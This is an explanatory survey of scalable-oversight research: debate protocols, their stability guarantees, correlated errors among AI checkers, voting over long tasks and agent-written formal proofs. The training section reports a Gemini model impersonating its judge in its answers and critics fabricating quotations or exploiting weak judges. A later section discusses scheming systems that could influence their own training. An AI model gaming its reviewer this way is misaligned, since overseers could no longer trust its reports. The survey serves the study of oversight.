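In recursive debate, one AI system, the defender, answers a question and splits its answer into smaller claims. The other, the critic, picks one to attack. The defender splits that claim too, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. The person judges only this last claim, and whichever system is right about it wins the whole debate.

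*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The critic objects that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step on that input. The critic picks a step that calls a software library and denies that the library behaves as the defender says. The defender cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

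Beth Barnes, a researcher who worked on debate, described the process on the podcast AXRP (2021). The defender has a tree of claims in mind, and the critic moves down it looking for a flawed leaf. A tree that splits into ten claims at each of three levels has 1,000 leaves, but the judge sees only one. That leaf is evidence about the other 999 only because the critic could have led the judge to any of them and had a reason to choose a flawed one.

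### A critic that can find every flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge has to read if the debaters have unlimited computing power. They consider yes-or-no questions that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from two others. The debate has three steps:

1. The defender writes down the output of every gate.
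2. The critic either accepts this record or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, its recorded output and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits. With a million gates, that is about 23 bits of a million-bit record, about 20 to name the gate and 3 to check it. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits.

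A single wrong gate can reverse the answer, but this fragility doesn't make the judge's job harder, because the critic points directly to the wrong gate. The judge also knows what every gate should do and how the gates connect, so there is no dispute about how to combine them. An overseer of a real plan can't count on a critic finding the faulty part, or on knowing how the parts combine.

### A flaw that nobody can find

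*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how recursive debate fails when the critic knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. In the standard example, a number with several hundred digits is the product of two large primes, and the defender claims that it is prime. The defender divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic picks an interval, the defender divides that into ten smaller ones, and they continue until one candidate is left, which the judge can test by division.

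Both debaters can use a fast calculation, the Miller–Rabin test, to learn that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one interval contains a factor. But to choose the right interval, the critic would have to factorise the number, and no one knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. The critic can only guess, and almost every path ends at a number that isn't a factor, so the defender nearly always wins with a false claim.

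This is an *obfuscated argument*. Both sides know that one of the parts is false, but neither can feasibly find out which. In this example the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test too, but often no such test exists. The judge also cannot rely on a critic who says there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any long, sound argument.

Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier remedy from 2024, requires the defender to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For the program, the defender would have to write documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible objection in advance. This solves the problem, but recursive debate saves work mainly by having the defender explain only what the critic attacks, and that saving is lost.

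### Prover-estimator debate

In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic no longer has to find the flaw. It becomes an *estimator*, which assigns probabilities to the parts. The defender becomes a *prover*, which earns money, in effect, by betting against those probabilities. The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability *p* that the original claim is true.
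2. The prover declares *p* too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* parts.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
4. A trusted random process draws one combination from these probabilities. The combination rule turns it into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true or 0 for false.
5. If the prover declared *p* too low, it earns the verdict minus *p*. If it declared *p* too high, it earns *p* minus the verdict. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.
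6. The prover chooses one part, and they repeat the process from step 2 with that part and the estimator's probability for it.
7. At the bottom, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Step 5 checks whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose the estimator gave the claim a 90% chance of being true, but its probabilities for the parts imply only a 60% chance. A prover that declared 90% too high then earns 0.3 on average. The stakes increase by a fixed factor at each level, so the human judgement at the end counts most.

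Suppose the prover's argument has ten parts, which must all be true for the argument to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can consistently give each part a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. If the prover picks a part and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that it is right and loses 0.9 the one time it is wrong. On average it gains nothing, so hiding a flaw doesn't help the prover if it can't find the flaw either.

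Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. The estimator needs computation comparable to the prover's when there are few parts, but the amount includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten.

### Stability, and a correction

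An honest prover can run into the same difficulty. Suppose all ten parts are true, but a dishonest estimator gives each part 90% and the whole argument 0%. Its estimate for the whole is off by 100 points, but its estimate for each part is off by only 10, so the prover gets little reward for exposing the error. The protocol therefore cannot distinguish this true argument from the obfuscated false one.

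The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only arguments that are *ρ-stable*. This means that for every ε:

if each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict on the whole is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × ε.

In the ten-part argument, ε can be 0.1 while the whole is certain to be wrong, so *ρ* must be at least 10. A program's author could offer a more stable argument by supplying overlapping tests, so that the verdict doesn't depend on any one of them. Over *d* levels, an honest prover with a *ρ*-stable argument earns an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹. With three levels, that is 1/16 for *ρ* = 2 but only 1/10,000 for *ρ* = 10, which is a very weak training signal.

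Instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. A true argument may lose if it is unstable, but a debater still does not benefit on average from making a false one.

The definition of stability changed in July 2026, when three researchers who had joined the project found and fixed an error in the main theorem. The old definition used conditional probabilities, the chance that one part is wrong given the answers to others. The new one limits only each part's marginal probability of error, its overall chance of being wrong, and allows the errors to be correlated in any way.

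This condition is harder to meet. Suppose a plan fails only if at least five of its ten parts fail, and each part has a 10% chance of failing. If the parts fail independently, the plan fails about 0.16% of the time. If failures come in groups of five, it can fail 20% of the time. The new definition has to cover the second case, so *ρ* is 2.

### Picking parts at random

Li and colleagues, all of whom also worked on the corrected version of prover-estimator debate, published a simpler protocol in October 2026. It has no probability estimates from the critic and works like this:

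1. The defender splits its claim into parts and answers each one. Under the agreed combination rule, these answers must produce the defender's answer to the whole, or it loses.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the rule is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit set in advance, the defender loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks a part at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and they repeat the process with that part.
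4. A person judges the last part. The defender wins if it gave the right answer.

The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, written *ρ*. To calculate it, start with the defender's answers. A *sensitive block* is a set of parts whose answers, if we reversed them all, would change the verdict on the whole. Give each part *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of at least 0, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then

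*ρ* = the smallest possible value of *t*₁ + … + *t*_q.

The critic picks part *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/*ρ*. If the defender's verdict on the whole is wrong, the parts it got wrong form a sensitive block, since correcting them all would correct the verdict. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, so the critic picks a wrong part with probability at least 1/*ρ*. The critic only has to understand how the verdict depends on the parts, not where the mistake is.

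Li and colleagues illustrate this with their majority vote over published papers. Suppose there are 600 papers, and the defender reports that 400 of them support the claim. The majority disappears only if at least 100 of those reports are wrong. A weight of 1/100 on each of the 400 papers is therefore enough, and *ρ* = 400/100 = 4. If there is no majority for the claim, checking one of the 400 papers at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a false report.

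If the defender instead reports support from 50 papers out of 99, one false report is enough to overturn the majority. Each of the 50 papers is a sensitive block on its own and needs a weight of 1, so *ρ* = 50. The critic would have to check all 50 to rule out a mistake. With a limit of 10, the defender would lose even if its count were correct, so some true claims can't win. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because people's judgements of papers are imprecise and the argument fails if any one of the 50 is wrong.

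This *ρ* is also the smallest value for which the combination rule is *ρ*-stable, so both protocols work for the same kinds of argument. The newer protocol, by Li and colleagues, gives a stronger guarantee because it makes honesty the best strategy for each side on every question, whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty on average over many questions, provided that the estimator adapts to the prover's strategy.

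### How many judgements it takes

After *d* levels, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. The number of debates needed for a reliable verdict is therefore roughly proportional to *ρ*ᵈ.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if the only way to learn how a person would judge something is to ask. If every step has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* and every leaf is a different question, a verdict that is right with probability 1 − ε takes at least

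(1 − 2ε) × *ρ*ᵈ

judgements. When *ρ*ᵈ is 1,000, being right 95% of the time takes at least 900. This is true even if the critic is honest and can see the whole tree.

The 23-bit result doesn't contradict this, because it counts only what the judge reads after the critic has found the flaw. Li and colleagues' bound also counts the judgements the critic needs to find it. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the questions a person has to answer to one, but the debaters then have to work through the entire tree.

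The most natural rule for an overseer, "safe if every part is safe", also takes the most work to check. Li and colleagues note that the sensitivity of a logical AND equals its number of parts when all of them are true. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, uses their definition to extend this to plans that can survive some failures.

Suppose a plan has *n* parts, the defender answers that all of them are safe, and the whole fails only if at least *k* parts fail. The sensitive blocks are the sets of *k* or more parts. If each part has a weight of 1/*k*, every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and all the parts together weigh *n*/*k*. No smaller total is possible, because the *k* lightest parts would then weigh less than 1 between them. So

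*ρ* = *n*/*k*.

"Every part is safe" is the case *k* = 1. With *q* parts, it has *ρ* = *q*, and over *d* levels *ρ*ᵈ equals *q*ᵈ, the number of leaves in the tree. Sampling saves nothing. Here are the figures for ten parts at each of three levels, with the same rule at every level:

| The whole fails if | *ρ* | *ρ*³ | Fewest bad leaves behind a false claim, out of 1,000 | Debates for a 95% chance of finding one |
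|---|---|---|---|---|
| any part fails | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 2,995 |
| at least 5 parts fail | 2 | 8 | 125 | 23 |

Under the second rule, a false claim at the top needs five false claims below it, each of those needs five more, and so on down to at least 125 bad leaves. Under the first rule, one bad leaf is enough. An overseer would do better to check all 1,000 leaves once than to keep picking them at random.

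A plan with more redundancy therefore takes less work to check. Suppose the hospital's agent claims that the new copy is sound, that the old store will stay in place and that the backups will be kept. Any one of these would save the records, so the records are in danger only if all three claims are false. Here *n* = *k* = 3, so *ρ* = 1, and checking any one claim would expose the danger.

The sensitivity also depends on which answer the defender gives. Under the rule "safe if every part is safe", suppose the defender instead answers that the plan is unsafe because only the fourth part is unsafe. Only a mistake about that part could change the verdict, so *ρ* = 1. Confirming a specific danger can therefore take a single judgement, rather than the judgement of every part needed to confirm that there is no danger.

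### If the combination rule is wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the combination rule is correct. If it is wrong, the verdict on the whole can be wrong even when the defender answers correctly about every part. In the plan with the burner and the napkins, the defender can truthfully answer that both steps are safe, so every check finds a correct answer and the defender wins with a false claim, however many debates the overseer runs. Neither the value of *ρ* nor the critic's sampling reveals the error, because both come from the same mistaken rule.

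A rule can also be wrong by being too lenient. Suppose an overseer believes the ten-part plan can survive four failures at every level, and runs the 23 debates in the table. If a single failure would actually ruin the plan, and one of the 1,000 leaves is bad, those debates have only about a 2.3% chance of finding the bad leaf.

Li and colleagues guard against this by requiring that people can easily verify each split. An overseer could also add one more part to each split, a claim that the other parts don't interact in ways the rule ignores. By the same kind of derivation as before, this adds 1 to *ρ*, because an error in that claim alone can change the verdict. With ten parts and *k* = 5, *ρ* goes from 2 to 3, and *ρ*³ goes from 8 to 27. The extra debates may be manageable, but the added claim, like the last statement in Harth's explanations, may be as hard to judge as the whole.

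Even a correct verdict doesn't make the whole exchange safe, because a debater can choose among honest winning arguments to influence the judge in other ways (Holland, Zhu and Xue, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026).

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Most experiments on debate are simpler than these protocols because the judge reads a short exchange about a complete answer rather than about a single leaf of a large tree. They provide evidence about whether opposing arguments help a judge, as recursive debate requires, but not about whether verdicts on small parts add up to a correct verdict on the whole.

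*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments with people. Across its five studies, 507 participants chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Some read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, an arrangement called consultancy. AI models also judged the debates.

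| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for consultancy and for Claude Sonnet 4 were small enough to be due to chance. About half the people started with a mistaken belief about the topic, which partly explains why their first answers were so poor. Even after the debate, only 57.6% of answers were correct, which is not much better than tossing a coin. The weighted vote, which gave more confident people more influence, did better. When people instead discussed the debate in a group, they gained nothing beyond what they had gained from reading it.

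Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a partial explanation of why debate would help one AI judge and hurt another. They paired a stronger model, which wrote and criticised answers to programming and logic problems, with a weaker model that judged them. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and most of the gain came from rejecting wrong ones.

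In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic had written. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the arguments instead of testing them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that the same three pairings also improved on mathematics.

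Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critique, so overseeing answers that a judge can see in full may take little effort. This result doesn't show whether further rounds would help with arguments too large to read, which are the kind recursive debate is meant to handle.

### Training with debate

Debate is also meant to improve AI systems during training, when a system has many chances to discover what fools its judge. Exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well is called reward hacking. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated this training on ten programming problems by selecting, from up to 20 answers, the one most likely to convince the judge. Without a critic, the judge accepted answers more often as a result of this selection, but the answers were less accurate. Adding a critic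 removed this effect.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found the same pattern in actual training. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and late in training it did this in almost every answer. The judge's scores rose while accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed almost half of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

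The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so a judge who confirmed the critic's objection might have to solve the problem anyway, which removes much of the benefit of checking only one part.

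The only training experiment here that uses prover-estimator debate had a poor result. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model on questions about long texts, with a stronger model supplying the correct answers for the parts. The copies exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful, rather than learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou argue that the model's small size is not the only cause, because the theory assumes that each side finds a nearly optimal response to the other, and ordinary training may not achieve that. Their argument is reasonable, but such a small model is a weak test of it, since the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training.

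## How errors in the parts add up

Even a correct combination rule can give the wrong overall verdict if some of the verdicts on the parts are wrong. How likely this is depends on the rule, how often each reviewer makes a mistake, and whether the reviewers tend to make mistakes at the same time.

### When every part must be right

Suppose a plan has *n* parts and the verdict on part *i* is wrong with probability *p*ᵢ. Under the rule "safe if every part is safe", one wrong verdict can be enough to let a dangerous plan through. The *union bound* limits the chance of at least one error:

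P(at least one verdict is wrong) ≤ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ.

This is true however the errors are related, because the sum counts an occasion with several errors several times. For 1,000 parts with an error rate of 0.1% each, though, the bound says only "at most 100%". The true figure could be almost anything:

| How the errors occur | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 always occur together | 0.1% |
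| Independently | 63% |
| Never two at once | 100% |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰. The last row resembles an obfuscated argument, in which exactly one part is false every time. Errors that occur together are less of a problem here, because they leave more occasions with no errors.

To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% for a plan with 1,000 parts using the union bound, an overseer needs an error rate of at most 0.001% for each part. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test cases with no mistakes.

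### When the parts back each other up

Suppose ten studies each support the claim that an AI system is safe, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and one sound study is enough to establish the claim. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten studies are wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

But suppose all ten rely on an assumption that is false 5% of the time, and are all wrong whenever it is false. Then they are all wrong at least 5% of the time, which is 500 million times as often as if their errors were independent. Adding an eleventh study that relies on the same assumption would not reduce that 5%.

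The same correlation helps if every study has to be right. The second column below keeps each study's error rate at 10% and treats errors not caused by the assumption as independent.

| | Independent errors | Shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At least one study is wrong | 65% | 45% |
| All ten studies are wrong | 0.00000001% | 5% |

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar calculation for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are perfectly correlated, using all ten is no safer than using one. They also compare seven real techniques and tentatively conclude, from theory rather than measurements, that many would fail under the same conditions.

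For two checkers there is an exact formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If the checkers accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, they both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one checker misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%, the share that both miss is 0.5% if their errors are independent and at most 5% however their errors are related. A correlation of only 0.25 raises it to about 2.1%. A less accurate second checker can therefore be the better choice. With the same first checker, an independent second checker that misses 20% of false claims leaves 2% undetected, while one that misses only 5% leaves 5% undetected if it fails only where the first does.

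### How often AI checkers make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven developers answer 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. Each model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on between 28% and 36% of the questions. Multiplying the models' separate rates shows what to expect from independent errors:

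| | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All nine right | about 29 | 290 |
| All nine wrong | fewer than 1 | 51 |

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. People disagree on many of the questions, and several of the models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to other work. But the panel also gained little or nothing over its best member in Kohli's other tests.

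Better models may not make errors less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a model's internal activity and judge whether a claim was true. Pairing different model families lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

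They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Suppose both checkers are asked whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both answer yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. The test misses cases where both get the comparison backwards, because each checker's answers are then consistent.

Measuring how often pairs of checkers are wrong together doesn't show how often all of them will be. Suppose two checkers are each wrong half the time, independently. If a third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. If it is wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, all three are never wrong together. In both cases, the errors of any two checkers are independent.

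Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among 67 models. The models all failed together on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, whereas a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed figure is based on only 17 such problems, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

### A million steps without an error

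Checking each part several times can make its error rate extremely low if the checks don't keep making the same mistake. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got one move in 1,000 wrong would have about a 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ chance of getting them all right.

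Their system works as follows:

1. Each call to the language model covers one move. The model receives a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the position that results.
2. The system discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It collects responses until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, then passes that answer to the next step. In the main experiment, *k* was 3.

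To predict the success rate, suppose each response is right with probability *p*, where *p* is more than one half, and all the wrong responses give the same answer. This is the worst case for voting. Any race that the right answer wins, say by 5 votes to 2, has a mirror image that the wrong answer wins by 5 to 2. With *k* = 3, the first race is (*p*/(1 − *p*))³ times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins a step with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ), and the chance that all *s* steps are right is

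1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)ˢ.

With an error rate of one in 1,000, this gives:

| Lead required, *k* | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The vote lead needed for a given success rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At this error rate, a lead of 3 takes about three valid responses per step. Asking for more moves per call would make voting harder, because two responses agree only if every move matches. Under the paper's cost formula, 10,000 moves per call would cost over 10,000 times as much as one move per call.

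The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and made every move correctly. In an earlier test, the researchers had run the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got no step wrong both times.

However, the errors in the full run were not completely independent. When the researchers counted long and badly formatted responses as votes, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two they expected. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. These long responses were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but discarding both long and badly formatted responses removed some of the repeated mistakes.

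One step took 18 votes before the right answer won. In the wrong responses the paper prints for this step, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it moved disk 13 instead of disk 2.

### Why the puzzle suits this method

The strategy in the prompt solves the whole puzzle. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move with another disk. The combination rule is therefore correct from the start, and the model never has to plan. The position contains all the information required for the next call. Each step has exactly one right answer, so a program can count votes by exact match. Because the steps are similar, the researchers could estimate the error rate from a sample of them.

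Voting fails if the model usually makes the same mistake on a step, and requiring a larger lead makes failure more likely. If the model misreads a step 60% of the time, the right answer wins only 23% of the time with *k* = 3 and 1.7% with *k* = 10. One such step in a million would probably ruin the run. In the hospital's plan, asking the same model repeatedly whether to shorten the backup period wouldn't help if none of the calls included the fact that the new copy was untested.

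Meyerson and colleagues also report early experiments in which AI agents choose how to split a multiplication problem and vote on the split. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers it was given. The agents did more than follow a supplied strategy, but multiplication still has exact answers.

Starting each step with a fresh call also prevents one mistake from misleading the model for the rest of the task. Most agents keep their earlier work in view. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how often such agents made an error after a right or wrong step:

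| Type of work | Next step wrong after a right step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

If the chance of an error at each step depended only on the previous step, the software agents would get about 4.8% of steps wrong in the long run and complete 39% of 30-step runs without an error. If errors were independent and had the same average rate, they would complete only 23% without an error. Clustered errors therefore leave more runs error-free, but once a run goes wrong, later steps are much less likely to correct it.

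### Correct findings and a wrong safety assessment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that people could combine correct research into a dangerously wrong conclusion. They imagine AI agents researching whether a new, more capable AI system is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. People or agents then combine the findings into an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming.

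In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that the system is safe, but all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Each paper may state its own uncertainty correctly. If someone treats them as independent, though, the assessment will be far too confident. They describe three sources of correlation:

- the agents may share weights, training data and training methods, including the biases of a common reward model;
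- the human reviewers may have the same biases;
- the studies may use the same assumptions, methods and concepts.

Some of these links are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others may involve a whole group of papers even if no two are correlated, as in the three-study example. The links can also change suddenly. If the new system learns to influence its own training, every paper that ruled this out may fail at once.

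Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but it would require trusting the agent that chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, including networks that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, though these networks include only the dependencies that someone has noticed.

They conclude that existing oversight protocols can't satisfactorily combine the verdicts on separate parts when those verdicts are correlated probabilities. Debate usually treats a claim as a deduction from smaller claims, whereas a safety assessment has to weigh uncertain evidence. Some parts will also remain matters of judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another.

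### What stability in debate can guarantee

The corrected version of prover-estimator debate, published two months later, partly answers this objection. It limits the error in the whole to *ρ* times the largest error rate among the parts, however correlated the parts are. For ten equally reliable parts that must all be right, this is the union bound. If the conclusion fails only when all ten are wrong, *ρ* is 1, so ten studies with error rates of 10% give a limit of 10%. An overseer who used this limit would not mistakenly arrive at one in ten billion, the figure that comes from treating the studies as independent.

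But the limit is only an upper bound on the risk, which is about 5% in the example with the shared assumption. Since *ρ* is at least 1 whenever the verdict depends on the parts, this method can never guarantee a lower error rate for the whole than for the least reliable part. If an overseer needs a risk of one in a million and each study is wrong 10% of the time, someone has to show that the errors are independent enough, which is a claim about all the studies together.

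The estimator's probabilities can describe correlations between the parts of a single claim, but in the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, only the probability of the chosen part passes to the next level. The estimator therefore has no joint probability for two studies in different branches that rely on the same assumption. The guarantee can still hold, because it assumes a correct combination rule and correct human judgements at the lowest level. If the shared assumption is false and the judges believe it, the guarantee no longer applies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

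One partial remedy is to evaluate the shared assumption as a separate part. The chance that all ten studies fail is at most the chance that the assumption is false, plus the chance that they all fail although it is true. If the remaining errors are independent, the second chance is tiny. The overseer can then see that halving the doubt about the assumption would nearly halve the total risk, while ten more studies based on it would barely reduce that risk. A critic in a debate could help by pointing out such assumptions, but only if it recognises them.

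### How training for approval selects errors

Reviewers' mistakes may also become correlated with those of the AI system they review, because training rewards whatever the reviewers approve. Suppose that, of 100 reports an agent writes, ten contain a calculation error and ten others draw a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. If the reviewer catches 90% of the calculation errors but only 10% of the unsupported conclusions, one calculation error and nine unsupported conclusions get through.

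If the agent is then trained to win approval, it has a strong incentive to stop making calculation errors but little incentive to stop drawing unsupported conclusions. Once the calculation errors are gone, the reports are better overall, but the reviewer catches only one of the ten remaining errors, compared with half of all errors before. The reviewer's past record now makes the check look more reliable than it is. If unsupported conclusions also win more approval than cautious ones, training may make them more common.

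Choosing the best of many answers has a similar effect. Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong in a way that the reviewer finds more convincing than any right answer. A randomly chosen answer has a 1% chance of being such a mistake. If the system submits the most convincing of 20 answers, the chance rises to 18%, and with 100 answers it rises to 63%, even if nothing in the system intends to deceive.

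Bowkis and colleagues expect this process to concentrate errors in AI research where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Reports produced by training against the same reviewer could then share the same weakness, just as the ten studies shared an assumption. There is already evidence that training can exploit a judge's weaknesses. For example, the Gemini model learned to impersonate its judge while its accuracy fell. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, so their claim about errors that survive careful human review is still a prediction.

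*Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) recommends checks whose reliability depends as little as possible on how an AI system produced its answer, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. It also suggests changing checkers and comparing their verdicts with correct answers kept out of training. Its experiments are simulations, so they don't show how well this would work with real models. The hospital could test its copied records by restoring them and comparing them with the originals, but there is no comparable way to establish in advance whether an experiment on today's AI systems will predict how a more capable one behaves.

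## AI work that was divided: proofs, agent teams and long tasks

Formal proof is the kind of AI work in which checking each part best establishes that the whole is correct. Formal proofs are written in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. In 2026, teams of AI agents wrote two very long proofs this way, piece by piece. When agents write software or research reports together, the interfaces between the parts are much vaguer, and splitting the work sometimes makes the result worse.

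### A proof in 29,511 pieces

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running one of the company's Claude models turned a simplified version of that proof into 13 million lines of Lean. It took them 11 days in August 2026.

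Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated each other's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's research group at Columbia University, which works like this:

1. An agent posts the exact statement of a theorem to a shared graph.
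2. If the theorem is too hard to prove directly, an agent splits it into smaller statements and links them to it.
3. Other agents ask the graph which unproved statements are ready to work on.
4. Lean checks each proof in its own file, which is separate from the file with the statement.

An agent that uses a lemma, or smaller theorem, needs to know only its statement, so a shorter proof can replace the original without changing anything else. A lemma's hypotheses are like the assumptions in assume-guarantee reasoning, and its conclusion is like the guarantee. Lean rejects any use of the lemma unless the agent has proved the hypotheses, so an unmet assumption cannot go unnoticed. The dependency graph has no loops, so lemmas cannot rely on one another in a circle.

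The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, and a mistake in any of them could leave a gap. The method therefore depends on a checker that makes practically no mistakes and uses little enough computation to run on everything.

Lean can't prevent agents from spending days trying to prove a false statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, reports that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone started to prove it, and caught several false ones early. They also corrected estimates of the work involved. One agent had labelled a lemma as a few days' work, but another noticed that its proof needed a major theorem that the project had rated at months. Agents could use the lemma knowing only its exact statement, but to plan the work they also had to know what its proof required.

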